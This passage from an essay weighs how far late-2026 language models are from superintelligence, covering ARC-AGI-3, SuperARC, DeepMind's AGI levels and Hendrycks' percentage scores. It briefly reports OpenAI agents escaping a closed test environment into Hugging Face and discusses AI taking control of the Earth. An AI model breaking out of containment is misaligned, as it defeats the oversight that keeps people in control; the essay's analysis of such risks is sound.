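The premise that more training and better software won't supply the faculty has been wrong before. People used to say that language models think in a single pass and so cannot follow long chains of reasoning. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this as its example of a limit that researchers overcame. The network still computes each word fragment in one pass, but the model can write down a step and read it in the next pass. Developers then trained models to use this text well as scratch paper.

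On 30 November 2026, Hotz called his earlier prediction that progress would level off "dumb". He had made it when GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 were the leading models, reasoning that mediocre training data would produce a mediocre model. Much of the newer training scores models on tasks, and a model can become better at those tasks than the people who wrote the text it first learned from. Hotz gave several models the first week's assignment from a programming course. GPT-6.2 Astra was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as three rivals' code.

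Marcus's best-known prediction did better. In February 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that pure scaling, meaning bigger networks and more data, had failed to produce AGI. Later progress relied heavily on other things. In a discussion at the World Science Festival, Marcus credited most of it to the harness, whose loops, conditionals and Python interpreters he counts as symbolic AI, the older tradition of programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. He also felt vindicated by GPT-6 Astra. In a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said the model was apparently a genuine advance and noted that it builds symbolic models of the world during some of its most impressive work.

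If Marcus is right about all of this, he correctly identified a missing ingredient in February 2025, and by his own account a commercial product had it nineteen months later, in September 2026. His diagnosis, even if correct, gave no indication of how long the ingredient would stay missing.

Optimists have a poor record too, mostly because they get dates wrong. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* scores as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Another company's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven, less than eleven months after the deadline.

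Language models have overcome limits where tools outside the network could supply the missing function, as notes do for memory and Python does for arithmetic. They have also overcome limits where a program could check the results, so that many attempts could replace a single reliable one. Neither approach works for the limits that have held so far, such as picking up tacit skill on the job.

A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a model makes a mistake in a fraction $e$ of its steps, and $k$ further copies review each step. Each copy catches a given mistake with probability $c$, except that a share $b$ of mistakes are of a kind that no copy recognises. The fraction of steps that are still wrong after review is

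$$e\left[\,b + (1-b)(1-c)^{k}\,\right]$$

In an invented example where $e$ is 10% and $c$ is 90%, two reviews bring the error rate down to 0.1% if the copies can recognise every kind of mistake. If they are blind to a quarter of the mistakes, two reviews bring it down to about 2.6%, and a million reviews leave it at 2.5%. More reviews cannot remove the mistakes that every copy is blind to. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own pilot experiment looks like a mistake of this sort.

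So the gap most likely to block everything else is the models' inability to notice when something has gone wrong in work that has no external check. The benefits of more copies, time and money all depend on that ability. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean catches errors, which is why weak judgement held the models back so little there. The failures don't show how long progress elsewhere will take, because that depends on whether developers can build similar checks for untidy work or train better judgement directly.

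### Games that children can play

Failures at things ordinary people manage are especially persuasive, and games have been the favourite example. In people, mental abilities tend to go together, so someone who excels at examinations can usually learn a video game and hold down an office job. If a model excels at examinations but gets lost in a children's game, its examination results must be weaker evidence of general ability than the same results would be in a person.

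That seems right, but it also undermines the conclusion that superintelligence is far off. If abilities don't go together in models as they do in people, then a model getting lost in a game is weak evidence about its other abilities. It is inconsistent to assume the human pattern when interpreting the failures but not the successes.

The examples have also changed quickly. For a long time language models struggled to finish Pokémon Red, a 1996 game that many children have completed, but Hotz notes that they have now beaten it. Some observers had complained that an earlier model won its fights by training one very strong creature to overwhelm its opponents, though human speedrunners, who compete to finish the game as fast as possible, use the same strategy.

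ARC-AGI-3 is a more careful test of the same ability. An agent enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the goal and how things behave before it can plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, one from its standard harness and one from a version that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A forum comment by intenex gives ARC Prize's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

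| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Each column shows the improvement in the model, and each row shows the effect of the harness. Both are large. The standard harness discarded Astra's reasoning between moves, and changing the software to keep that reasoning eliminated nearly all the remaining failures. Much of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore poor memory. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

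Language models have not yet mastered games. At the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra still wins far less often than top players do. Developers also pay attention to famous tests, so a model may do better on those than on lesser-known games. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score on its own benchmark would not prove AGI. But anyone who argued in July that a score of 7.8% showed a deep and lasting deficit had to revise that argument in September.

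### SuperARC

Hector Zenil and colleagues have tried to show how far language models are from superintelligence with mathematics instead of human comparisons. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) describes their test, which is based on the idea that understanding data means finding a short program that produces it. Such a program compresses the data and can keep running to predict what comes next. If intelligence requires finding such programs, and language models can't do so, then they are far from superintelligence however well they do on exams.

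In the scored part of the test, a model sees a short sequence of zeros and ones and must supply a formula that reproduces it. Take 0101010101 as an illustration. "Write 01 five times" is a real rule. A list of the positions where the ones occur is what the paper calls an ordinal answer. A third option is to print the sequence back unchanged. All three are correct, but the score values them very differently:

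$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

Here $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of sequences for which the model gave a real rule, a list of positions and a copy, respectively. Each $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well answers of that type compress the sequence, while wrong answers score zero.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 by listing positions every time. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 both scored 0.033, but Claude 3.5 found real rules for 6% of the sequences and got 80% wrong, while Claude 3.7 found no rules but listed positions correctly for 81%. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored zero, below older and smaller models that had only copied. The researchers' own method and the theoretical agent AIXI share the top row of the table, with a perfect score of 1.000.

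Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at basic abstraction while improving on tests built around people, and that progress needs symbolic methods like theirs. Marcus endorsed an earlier version of the work in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), saying that it fitted what he had argued for years.

The evidence is much too weak for the conclusion. Three leading models from three companies failed on 100% of items where copying a short string of digits, which any of them can do, earns credit. A problem with the prompt or the grading is at least as likely an explanation as a loss of basic ability. The newer models may also have attempted real rules and got them wrong, where the older ones played it safe, which would still be a failure but hardly a regression.

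The researchers' method gets a perfect score by design, because the formula uses that same method to measure compression. The method looks up short programs in a table prepared in advance and combines them. It can't fix a bug or hold a conversation, so a high score can't be sufficient for superintelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept this, and write that a system could excel at SuperARC while lacking common sense and social intelligence altogether.

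Models did significantly better when the test included whole-number sequences, but the researchers based the ranking on binary ones alone, reasoning that the models had memorised formulas for familiar numbers. This precaution is reasonable, but a person who recognises the prime numbers is also using memory, and we don't take that as a sign that they don't understand them. Copying a binary sequence that has no pattern also earns at most a hundredth of a point, even though it is the shortest possible description of that sequence.

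Later progress in mathematics is the strongest evidence against SuperARC as a measure of the distance to superintelligence. The paper treats this kind of compression as necessary for scientific understanding and mathematical creativity. Claude 4.5 scored zero, yet about a year later its successors were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Either those successors might do better on SuperARC, which would mean the deficit was short-lived, or they might still score zero, which would mean mathematics doesn't require whatever SuperARC measures. Neither possibility supports the view that the low scores showed superintelligence was far off. A model with a harness could also write a program that searches through short programs, roughly as the winning method does.

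### Human reasoning at machine speed

In an essay that Asia Times republished as *Superintelligence is no longer science fiction*, Smith argues that language models are already superintelligent. A hundred years ago, he writes, people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers had both, people kept the word for what computers still couldn't do, such as using language and recognising loose patterns. Language models, he says, now do most of those things about as well as a person, and they have kept the speed and memory of a computer. In his view, this combination makes them superintelligent because it lets them read an entire scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions, which no human can do.

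To the objection that the models are bad at some things, he answers that people are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit can distinguish sounds that he can't. Nobody takes these weaknesses to mean that humans aren't truly intelligent, and they didn't stop humans from taking over the planet.

When AI's record in mathematics consisted largely of solutions to minor problems left by Paul Erdős, Smith wrote that he would be surprised if AI did not soon reach superhuman mathematical reasoning. That prediction has held up very well. His account also explains why the models have improved much more in mathematics and code than in conversation. He suspects that people may already be close to the best possible at judgement and at finding patterns in sparse data, which would leave machines little room to do better.

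The comparison with animals fails, though, because humans never needed a rabbit's hearing to farm or build cities, whereas the things that models do badly, such as noticing that a result makes no sense, are part of the projects they would have to carry out. Epoch's trial of its own office work failed on this point. Such a weakness can spoil a whole project, however fast the model works.

This also casts doubt on the claim that the models reason at human level. Béchard argues in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* that if AGI arrives and combines human-level judgement with vast memory and extraordinary speed, something like Good's intelligence explosion starts to look plausible. Smith makes a similar argument but treats the condition as already met. He may be justified in doing so for proofs and code, but the evidence from late 2026 is against him on judgement in general.

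One of his examples shows how easily speed can be mistaken for intelligence. Researchers connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo, and the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. It tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might manage 20 to 30 in a good month, so one round equals 17 to 25 years of one person's work. But much of that speed came from the laboratory's robots, which would have run just as fast for a statistician using ordinary software.

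Smith's position is closer to the missing-faculty argument than it first appears. He bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an automated supply chain for making more AI. The critics say current models lack long-term memory. Smith calls the models superintelligent without it and the critics don't, but both think adding it would change a great deal.

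### "AGI has arrived"

The September claims were about AGI, but many people took them to mean that superintelligence was close. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He told Stratechery that the threshold might be the previous model, Astra or the next one.

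Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that Astra's training ran on Nvidia's chips. Huang's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false.

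Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The complaint about definitions is fair, since Huang has a respectable case by DeepMind's median-human standard but is perhaps a little early by Mollick's expert standard.

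The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing evidence on 10 September. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with the many tests people have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to tests of whether a machine could hold ordinary jobs. Astra's scores ranged from nearly perfect on the hardest FrontierMath problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society had no direct results for other proposed tests, such as the imitation game, for which it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

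It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can do, but claims about Astra's generality must be based on Astra's own work.

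Marcus has at least committed himself to a test. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*). If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. An early Metaculus forecast put his chance at 17% (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

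An ordinary adult might do four of the tasks: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write a short obituary without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any video game within hours. Two others, writing sound legal briefs and reliably producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, need an expert. The last four are at the limit of human ability. They are turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check and, with little or no human involvement, producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

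Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the scoring supports this objection. A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would score six. To reach eight, it would also have to do two of the tasks at the limit of human ability, which almost no human could do. Failing the bet would therefore be weak evidence against AGI in DeepMind's sense.

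Machine-checked proof is probably within reach, given Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The programs are more doubtful, because the bet requires reliable performance and Fable 5.1 resolved fewer than 40% of its runs on Real-SWE. Whether the discoveries count may depend on how the judges treat human help, because Alpöge guided much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There is no good evidence that the models can write prize-worthy novels.

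Even if everyone agreed that AGI is here, that would do little to show how near superintelligence is. Musser separates how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On that view, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with language models, a claim he and Peter Norvig published in 2023. If they were right, three years of AGI have passed without superintelligence.

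### Does a scale of intelligence predict power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a single scale for comparing mice, people and machines, and that we should be concerned with power instead, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have far more power than their ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions, and AI adds to those tools. A machine that outperforms an unaided person therefore might not outperform people who use AI themselves.

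Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people at many of the tasks that matter. Computers went far past people at chess, where human limits are severe, but much of the error in predicting elections comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence removes. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Smith also suspects that people are near the ceiling in some areas, but he thinks speed and memory are enough to make machines dominant regardless.

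Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between more code and more finished software, since organisations change more slowly than tools do. Their argument also explains why distance from superintelligence can be a poor guide to what AI will do next year. A system can be far from superintelligence by every definition and still do something consequential. For example, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident Brockman discusses in the Stratechery interview.

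That incident is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. The best reply to them is that, although no single scale exists and power is what counts, it also matters who is using the tools. A person with a chess computer was once stronger than the computer alone but no longer is, because the person now has nothing to add. If the same happens in research or computer security, people with AI will be barely stronger than AI alone, and people will keep their advantage only as long as they control the AI. The history of earlier tools can't settle whether they will keep control, because tools such as the steam engine could not choose their next task.

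For this reply to succeed, AI needs to be good enough at everything that one kind of project requires, including noticing its own mistakes, but it doesn't need to be better than people at everything. AI has nearly reached that point in mathematics, with a proof checker's help, but not in running a small research organisation. The forecasting prediction is a cleaner test of how much room there is to outperform people, because forecasts are scored against what happens, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as intelligence.

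## Can the gap be stated as a level or a percentage?

Levels and percentages are useful for describing a model, but they are poor measures of its distance from superintelligence, even though they would be the easiest way to state it. Researchers have developed careful versions of both, but nobody knows how far apart the levels are, and the best-developed percentage stops at the abilities of an educated adult, well short of superintelligence.

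### Five levels on two axes

The best-known scale of levels is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2024). They wrote the first version in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. The scale rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The chess program Stockfish beats every person at chess and can do nothing else, so it has the highest level of performance and almost no generality.

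| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
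| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For written English, that means people who are literate and fluent. This makes Level 2 harder to reach than it sounds. On a tax question, for example, the comparison is with the median tax adviser, who knows far more about tax than the median adult. Genewein and colleagues equate Level 2 with their median-human AGI, but the median-human standard is easier to meet on any task that most people never learn.

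A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2 but were still at Level 1 on most tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

Morris and colleagues base the scale on six principles. They judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking. It has to be both general and good at what it does. Physical skills are optional, but metacognitive ones, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help, are essential. Showing that a system can do the work is enough, because legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability can prevent deployment. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even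 if those are harder to score. Finally, the scale should describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, since people can use even a very capable system as a simple tool. Their autonomy scale starts at no AI and rises through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent, which acts entirely on its own. They expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or ASI, but developers already give substantial autonomy to systems below those levels. Claude's rewrite of Bun under one engineer was at least at the "expert" level, where the AI drives the work and a person guides it. A system's autonomy depends partly on its developer's decisions, so it is poor evidence of the system's capability.

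### Placing a model from late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2's level in the table depends on the task, if we use results from closely related models where it has none of its own. In mathematical proof it belongs at Level 4 or 5, depending on how much of the credit for the Riemann hypothesis goes to Levent Alpöge. Its level on freelance projects seems to be 1, since a system at the median of skilled adults should match a paid professional about half the time, and Fable 5 did so on 15.8% of projects.

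The overall level depends on which tasks "most cognitive tasks" includes, and Morris and colleagues do not specify them. The model would be at Level 2 or higher if the tasks were exam questions and self-contained programming problems, but probably at Level 1 if they were whole jobs.

"Levels of AGI" also doesn't settle what share of the tasks a system must pass. It says the share will probably be very high but below 100%, yet it also says a system can be assumed to have a level if it passes the majority of a benchmark at that level. The required share can determine the rating of a model whose abilities vary widely across tasks, though it would hardly matter for a model with even abilities. On an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, a model might perform at Level 3 on 60, Level 2 on 25 and Level 1 on 15. It would be an Expert AGI if a simple majority were enough, a Competent AGI if it needed 80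 tasks, and only an Emerging AGI if it needed 90.

Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks should be required, but they don't answer the question. If learning new skills were required, every current model might stay at Level 1, along with the ChatGPT of 2023, because its parameters are frozen. Level 1 would then cover too wide a range of models to be very informative.

Even a clear rating would not measure how far a system has left to go. Fortune (2024) compared DeepMind's scale with OpenAI's own, which included AI able to do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's executives had reportedly told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, "Reasoners", meaning systems that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. Fortune concluded that nobody could tell from this how close OpenAI was to AGI. Levels rank systems, but going from the 50th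 percentile to the 90th might take a month in one field and ten years in another. Morris and colleagues expect uneven progress, and think that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level much sooner.

### 57% of a well-educated adult

A percentage at least looks like a measure of distance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, and scores models from 0% to 100% against that standard.

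Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of human intelligence, and gave each 10 points. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group points to an underlying ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
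|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

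Long-term memory storage means keeping recently learned information. In a typical question, the model must summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before. Retrieval concerns knowledge the model already has, and GPT-5 lost points on it for making things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have no comparable published scores, so the 57% describes a model from 2025. The definition is a list of tasks that anyone can use to grade a newer model by hand, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders might arrive at different totals.

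### What one zero does to an average

The total is in effect the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, so a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that is not apparent from the total.

The geometric mean treats the same system very differently. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is stricter still. Here is what happens when nine abilities are perfect and only memory varies:

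| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a system is scored on ten equally weighted abilities and gets 100% on all of them except memory, where it gets 0%. It is 90% of the way to AGI by the arithmetic mean and 0% by the geometric mean. Raising its memory score to 1% adds 0.1 points to the arithmetic mean and 63 points to the geometric mean, although a user would barely notice the difference.

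Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between these averages by using a whole family of them. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores, written as fractions of 1, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. At 0 the formula itself breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean. The lower $p$ is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati's coherence score is the average of $M_p$ as $p$ runs from −1 to 1:

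$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

For GPT-5, Fourati starts from a total of 58%, one percentage point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The mean falls to 50% when $p$ is 0.5, to 16% when $p$ is 0, and to practically zero when $p$ is negative. Averaged over the whole range of $p$, GPT-5 scores 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

The 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. On GPT-5's current scores, that replacement gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while one thousandth gives 31% and one billionth gives 8%. The coherence score is less sensitive, but changing the replacement from one millionth to one thousandth still raises it from about 23% to 28%.

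Fourati argues that GPT-5's lower figure, 24% rather than 58%, is more realistic because people's abilities depend on one another and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. As evidence, he points out that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This evidence is weak because a share of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are different quantities, and two models are too few to show that the two are correlated.

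The argument about weakest parts is better, but how much a weakness matters depends on the job. A model can find a proof in one long session without remembering anything from last week, but it would need that memory to replace an accountant. No single value of $p$ is right for both jobs, and averaging over many values doesn't determine which one applies.

### What is a percentage point worth?

A score of 100% represents a highly proficient adult who has mastered every ability on the list. Many university graduates would presumably score lower, but the standard is still a single person. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people, and they list superintelligence as a separate concept outside the scale.

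The problem is clearest in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had all 10 points in 2025, for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can score no higher. The scale therefore misses the most striking progress of 2026, and a model at 100% could be only slightly more capable than an educated adult or a long way towards ASI.

The points are also unequal. Calculus is worth two points. A task such as planning a two-week trip through three cities, with fixed dates and limited flights, is worth one, and so is moving a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. Equal weights are a fair way to reward breadth, but they are no reason to think that equal gains take equal effort.

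The total score is a poor guide to how long the remaining gap will take to close. It rose by 30 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take about three more years. But 23 of those 43 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored exactly the same as GPT-4. All of the gain came from the other seven abilities. Progress on memory could stay at zero for a decade, or one new method could bring most of the missing points within months, and we can't tell from the total which is more likely.

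### "80% of the way to AGI"

Mark Chen of OpenAI said in 2026 that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. The remark seems to date from late August, when Heath (2026) published interviews with the company's leaders in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. A Chinese report, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, gives the figure along with an expectation that OpenAI would have an internal AGI system before the end of the year.

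These two statements show that the percentage can't be a share of the time needed. OpenAI was then more than ten and a half years old. If it had covered 80% of the way in those years at a steady pace, the last 20% would take over two and a half years, not four months. The company could still be right about the date, because progress might be speeding up, but then the 80% doesn't help predict it.

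It is also unclear whether the gap can be stated as a percentage of abilities, because the figure depends on how the scores are combined. A model that had no lasting memory but was perfect at everything else would score 90% by the arithmetic mean, about 38% by Fourati's measure and 0% by the geometric mean. Someone could honestly describe that model as nearly there or as less than halfway there.

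Greg Brockman had given a similar figure in the spring. In *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026), he put himself at "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task on a computer. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) notes that this was by his personal definition. His figure and Chen's are different people's estimates, so the difference of at most ten points does not measure OpenAI's progress over the five months between them. In early September, days after Chen's figure appeared, Brockman said that OpenAI might already have passed the threshold.

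A percentage makes more sense for work whose remaining steps are known. A builder can say that a house is 80% finished because the remaining work, such as the roof and the wiring, is on a list. Brockman seems to think of AGI this way, since he told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "line of sight" to it with text models. Critics who believe that models lack a faculty nobody knows how to build would deny that such a list exists. Chen's figure depends on OpenAI being right about this, so it can't be evidence that OpenAI is right.

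### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A deeper objection to the percentage is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Someone who hears ten digits once and repeats them backwards probably has a good working memory, and can probably also follow a complicated conversation. A language model can reread the digits in its input repeatedly, so its correct answer is much weaker evidence that it can follow such a conversation.

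Morris and colleagues would consider using psychological tests in an AGI benchmark only after someone had checked that the tests suit computing systems, since many may not measure the intended ability in a machine or resemble real tasks. This objection applies especially to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, because its categories come from how abilities vary together in people. GPT-5 combines full marks in mathematics with no lasting memory, a pattern one would hardly expect in a well-educated adult.

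Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this is a reason to test abilities one at a time. On a broad task, a model can use a strength to compensate for a weakness, and they call this a "capability contortion". For example, it can keep a huge amount of text in its context window instead of remembering it, or search for a fact it can't recall reliably. They argue that such workarounds are inefficient and fail on jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated context. They also recommend rephrasing questions, in case a model has trained on similar ones, and treat success on any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient.

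This is a good defence of the zero for memory as a diagnosis, since a broad test could easily hide a model's failure to learn on the job. It is less convincing as a defence of the zero as a score, because abilities are hard to distinguish from workarounds. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which allows it to reason in writing before it answers. Written reasoning is also a workaround for the limits of what a network can compute in one pass, yet it gets full credit.

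Whether graders count a file of notes as memory can greatly affect the coherence score, although Brockman calls the location of a model's memory a detail. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 with a memory score of 30% and no other change. On GPT-5's current scores, this would add 3 points to the total and about 30 to the coherence score. If a file of notes were good enough to earn that 30%, allowing it would raise the coherence score more than the two years of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did.

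### A profile of ten percentiles

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Shane Legg, omits the total. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

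Evaluators would first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks would stay private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms.

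This answers their complaint that earlier efforts, including the ten-point scheme, lack robust comparisons with people. Someone can check the claim "better than 70% of adults at reasoning", while a score of "seven points out of ten for reasoning" depends much more on who chose the questions.

The profile would also show where a system is weak. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

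Percentiles can make a small improvement look large. If nearly everyone scores between 70 and 80 on a test, a model that improves from 69 to 81 goes from near the bottom of the sample to near the top. And once a model outperforms everyone, its percentile can't rise any further. The profile could therefore show that a system is clearly not superintelligent, but it couldn't measure how far a superhuman ability exceeds the human range, or compare the system with an organisation.

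Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, with its built-in tools, because, they argue, the bare model is often hard to separate out and nobody uses it alone. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model becomes more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is still more useful for someone deciding what work to hand over. They also want separate tests of the actual work, since a profile can help explain why a system failed at a job but can't replace trying the system on that job.

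The most valuable addition is metacognition, which covers a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues don't include it as a separate ability among their ten, so a model could score 100% on their measure and still fail to notice its own mistakes. But Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method only with hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academic researchers to build the missing tests.

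## Can the gap be measured in hours of human work?

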